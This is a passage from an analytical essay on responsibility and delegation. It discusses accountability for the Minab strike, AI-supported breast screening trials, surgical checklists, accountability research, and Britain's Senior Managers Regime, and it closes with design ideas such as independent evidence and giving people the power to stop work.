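The case does not look like a responsibility void. The UN mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the finding, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, would ultimately be responsible for such a strike. By Naumov and Tao's test, whoever gave the final approval was responsible, because withholding it would have prevented the attack. How much blame that person deserves depends on what they knew.

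Accountability in Bovens's sense, which means answering to a forum that can impose consequences, has barely begun. In March, Hegseth announced an investigation by a general from outside Central Command, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported. The general submitted findings in April. A US official told CNN that the delay since then came from the need to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers. This is plausible given the chain of events, but it also means that the number of people involved has become one reason nobody has yet been held to account.

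Cohen also reports that by early July nobody had ordered a DIA review of the Minab strike, although the agency's analysts almost always review all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike. One of his sources said that the Pentagon was in "damage control" and wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job. The US official disputed this, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review. If the source is right, self-protection affected what the military learned after the strike, but this is not evidence that it affected the choice of target.

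In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished after the elections. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* reports that on 9 November the Republican congressman Thomas Massie filed articles of impeachment against Hegseth, accusing him of causing the deaths at Minab by dismantling rules meant to limit civilian casualties. Hegseth called the articles a politically motivated "farce" (Sampson, 2026, *Hegseth denounces ‘farce’ impeachment in first briefing since May*). On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), citing an article in The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike. No disciplinary action against anyone involved has become public.

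## When delegation lowers risk, and what designs help

Investigators mostly study decisions that went wrong, such as robodebt and the Minab strike, so their reports cannot show how often delegation fails or whether people would have done better without it. Researchers have tested whether people would have done better more directly, by comparing delegates with the people who would otherwise have decided.

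### Formulas against experts

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared experts' judgements about human health and behaviour with the predictions of formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The formulas were more accurate regardless of how experienced the experts were. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included clinical interviews.

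According to Kuncel (2013), earlier reviews suggest that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision. A county could therefore send the hydrologist to look at the seepage and use a formula to combine her report with the rainfall and the water level. But Grove and colleagues' studies concern patients and other people, and such cases are common enough for researchers to check many predictions. Few dams fail, so there is much less data on which to base a formula for dams.

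### Breast screening with one reader or two

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger test of AI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening procedures. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first estimated the risk of cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that high-risk mammograms then went to two radiologists and the rest to one, and that the system also gave the radiologists advice.

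Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it. The false-alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. Interim results had shown a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload, ecancer reported in January 2026. A cut that large implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one human reader.

The AI group's gain in detection was much larger than its fall in missed cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other group, while about 82 and 93 appeared between screenings. That difference of about 11 could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found with AI may have grown so slowly that the next screening would have caught them in time. However, the detection rate rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely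 that the system was mostly finding harmless ones. The trial is good evidence that most women do not need a second radiologist, but weaker evidence that the AI saves lives.

Advice from an AI system can also make radiologists miss more cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI advice, they detected 75 per cent of the cancers instead of 81 per cent, but their false-alarm rate fell from 33 to 14 per cent. The advice seems to have made them more reluctant to suspect cancer. The researchers had set the system up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so the result does not contradict the Swedish trial, but it does mean that hospitals should check how AI advice affects both missed cancers and false alarms.

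### Two studies of one checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, staff confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, any allergies and the number of sponges. They also introduce themselves by name and role. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

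*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar comparison across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

One likely reason for the difference is how the hospitals introduced the checklist. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local leader and a full-time data collector, and the researchers visited every hospital and told staff where their practice was deficient. Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist because the health ministry was going to publish how often they used it. The ministry did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent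 of operations, but *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (The Hospitalist, 2014) reports that Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations, and the odds of death fell only for the patients in those operations. This is weak evidence that completing the checklist saved lives, because staff may skip items when a patient is in immediate danger.

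The earlier study probably also overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff who know that researchers are studying them may take more care. With the checklist, the share of patients who received all six safety measures that the researchers tracked rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent, which seems a modest change to have halved deaths. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

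The Ontario study did not rule out a smaller benefit either. If the checklist caused the whole fall of 0.06 percentage points, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, also found mixed results. According to *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, the checklist is supposed to work partly by starting a conversation in which a nurse can correct a surgeon. A hospital cannot tell from the number of completed forms whether that conversation took place.

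### What people gain by sharing responsibility

Delegating to a group can also help the people making the decision. Marwa El Zein, Bahador Bahrami and Ralph Hertwig argue that people join groups partly because sharing responsibility protects them from regret, punishment and stress. For example, parents who must decide whether to end a baby's life support want less control than people usually do, but hesitate to give it up completely. Deciding with others lets them keep a say without taking full responsibility. Sharing responsibility can also make difficult acts safer. An employee who reports a powerful manager alone may lose their career, but employees are harder to dismiss when several report the same conduct.

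In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (2020), El Zein and Bahrami tested part of the argument in two online experiments with 125 and 496 people. In each round, participants either chose between two lotteries alone or cast one of five votes on which to play. After a bad result alone, they were more likely to join the group for the next round. But they were also more likely to leave the group after a bad result there, so some of them may just have wanted a change. About half of the participants either almost always played alone or almost always joined the group.

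The more useful finding for an organisation is that people who decided alone chose worse lotteries in the round after a bad result than after a good one, while people who decided in a group did not. An official who has ordered a needless evacuation might likewise judge the next storm more clearly if colleagues had shared the decision. But participants who voted in a group also paid less attention to how much each lottery was worth. The bonus at stake was at most one dollar or one pound, so the experiments cannot show how strong either effect would be when lives are at risk.

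### Having to explain one's reasoning

An organisation could try to keep these benefits while making each person think as carefully as they would alone. Psychologists have mostly tested this by telling people that they will have to justify their decision. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) distinguishes three responses. People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt its view. People who don't know, and have not yet taken a position, look for weaknesses in their own thinking. People who have already taken a position work on defending it.

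Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock also concluded, in a 1999 review of the research, that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion, do not know the views of those they will answer to, and expect them to care about accuracy and sound reasoning. An inquiry that the county announces after the dam fails comes too late. The official would need to know before the storm that a panel will ask for her reasons whatever she decides, even if the dam holds.

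Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested accountability in their flight simulator. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability therefore worked better than training, but in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias*, telling airline pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

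*Do the Right Thing* reports another difference between students and professionals. In a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led advertising agency staff to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, even if it was not the most accurate. One would expect this of people who know what their superiors want to hear, as most county officials do.

Accountability can also make people avoid decisions. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1994 that people who had to justify a decision about a drug with dangerous side effects were more likely to put it off or leave it to someone else. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, add that accountability can make people more defensive and more committed to failing projects. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that answering to several audiences at once can cause "analysis paralysis".

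Sometimes accountability changes which errors people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at spotting countries that are building nuclear weapons, but differ in how many false alarms they will accept to avoid a miss. When the evidence is ambiguous, pressure can move an analyst from one error towards the other but cannot eliminate both. A county that punishes only missed dam failures will therefore get more evacuations, but perhaps no better judgement about which dams will fail.

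Whoever delegates a decision must also choose whether to judge officials by how they reach decisions or by the results. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine laboratory experiments and found no overall difference in performance. Judging results worked better for complex tasks and judging the process worked better for simple ones, but findings varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity. Results are a poor guide when disasters are rare, because an official who ignores a 3 per cent chance of failure will look right 97 per cent of the time.

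People can manipulate both outcome and process standards. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if profits rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. People judged on process can end up spending their effort on looking rigorous. A panel could make this harder by choosing a few decisions at random and asking what evidence would have changed the official's mind.

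### Naming one person in advance

The panel also has to know whose reasons to ask for. After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame with a "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, saying that everyone had taken part in a decision. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016, is meant to prevent this. Each bank must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect, so regulators have to prove that the manager did not take them.

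In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts afterwards. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the company supplying the system was ready. In a failure like this, the bank, its board and the supplier can each blame the others, and naming a manager in advance gave the regulator somebody to question.

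A regulator's power to punish people is not evidence that the regime prevents failures. When the authority evaluated the regime in 2020, most firms reported better behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. All the banks joined at the same time, and other reforms were changing the industry, so there was no suitable comparison group. The regime shows that a whole industry can adopt named responsibility, but there is little evidence of how many bad decisions this has stopped.

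Naming one person also has drawbacks. The manager may make defensive decisions, and colleagues may feel that a problem is no longer theirs. After a failure, an organisation can use the named person as a scapegoat, as if that person's guilt cleared everyone else. The TSB board had also approved the move to the new system. Firms must record who is responsible for what, and in 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime to reduce the burden.

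The regime lets committees keep making decisions, which preserves their expertise, but makes one member answerable for whether the committee had the facts it needed. Under Naumov and Tao's elected-dictatorship theorem, a procedure with no diffusion at all would have to give one manager sole control of each decision, which the regime does not do. At the dam, the county could have the committee advise and the official decide, recording her reasons if she rejects its advice.

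### Writing judgements down before the meeting

A named official will get less from her advisers if they have already copied one another's views. She could ask each adviser to write down an estimate and the facts behind it before anyone speaks. This preserves differences between their estimates that discussion might remove, and it brings out facts that only one adviser knows, as it did for Li and colleagues' groups of AI agents.

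Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in a 2011 experiment that people who saw one another's estimates gave more similar answers, and that the average of those answers became less accurate. In a later analysis of the same data, individual participants had usually improved by moving towards the others. This may be why advisers do not notice when a meeting has made the average they give an official less accurate.

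The evidence for this remedy comes almost entirely from laboratories. Collecting estimates takes time, which matters when the dam may fail by midnight. The remedy could also conflict with accountability, because people who must answer for an estimate they have signed tend to defend it. The official could reduce this risk by collecting the first estimates anonymously and holding people to account only for their final ones.

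### Giving checkers separate evidence

Separate estimates help less if they all rely on the same faulty photograph. In the earlier example, three inspectors who sometimes shared drone photographs all missed the same crack about 2.1 per cent of the time. Two equally skilled inspectors who always used separate evidence would both miss it only 1 per cent of the time. The county could therefore miss fewer cracks by dismissing one inspector and spending the money on a second set of photographs.

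Breast screening offers some evidence from real practice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. Cases that the system scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had suspected cancer. This worked better than two radiologists alone. Some of the benefit may have come from adding a third reader rather than from hiding its result. Separating the two effects would require a trial that compares hidden with visible scores.

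Hiding the score also means losing the reduction in radiologists' work seen in the Swedish trial, where the AI system's estimate allowed most mammograms to go to one radiologist. A hospital short of radiologists may reasonably prefer to keep that reduction. A military command choosing targets has a stronger reason to gather separate evidence, because an error in its database can mislead every reviewer at once.

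### Letting people stop the work

None of these measures helps much if the person who finds the fault cannot act on it. Thiokol's engineers could object to Challenger's launch, but their managers could overrule them. Suppose five engineers review a launch. Each notices a fatal fault 60 per cent of the time, and each wrongly sees one in 2 per cent of sound launches. If their mistakes are independent, the two decision rules compare as follows:

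| Who can stop the launch | Faulty launches stopped | Sound launches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the five | 68% | Less than 0.01% |
| Any one of the five | 99% | 9.6% |

If one launch in a hundred has a fatal fault, letting any engineer stop a launch is worthwhile when a disaster is more than about 31 times as bad as a needless delay. Losing a crew surely exceeds that threshold. The delays might be harder to justify in an insurance office where any of five clerks could block a payment.

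The engineers may check less carefully if they know that four others can also stop the launch. In this example, though, each engineer's chance of noticing a fault could fall from 60 to about 21 per cent before the rule caught fewer faults than a majority vote did at 60 per cent. Fear is a more serious problem, because whoever stops the launch faces the anger over a delay while the others share the benefit, as in the volunteer's dilemma. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a false alarm is unlikely to use her power to stop the launch.

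A short, automatic pause would make the power to stop work easier to use. An engineer could stop a launch countdown for two hours while somebody checked the seals, and a named manager would then have to record the reason for restarting it. The evidence for giving people this power comes mainly from disasters in which somebody saw the danger but could not stop the work. Those cases exclude occasions when stopping would have been unnecessary, and a trial large enough to count prevented disasters would be hard to run.

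The reviewer of the dam's AI system can cancel an evacuation order, which protects the town from false alarms, but she also needs the power to issue one when the system does not. The county could give her that power and a direct line to the technician at the dam, so that she has some evidence besides the system's output. It should not judge her by how often she agrees with the system, since that would discourage her from using either power.
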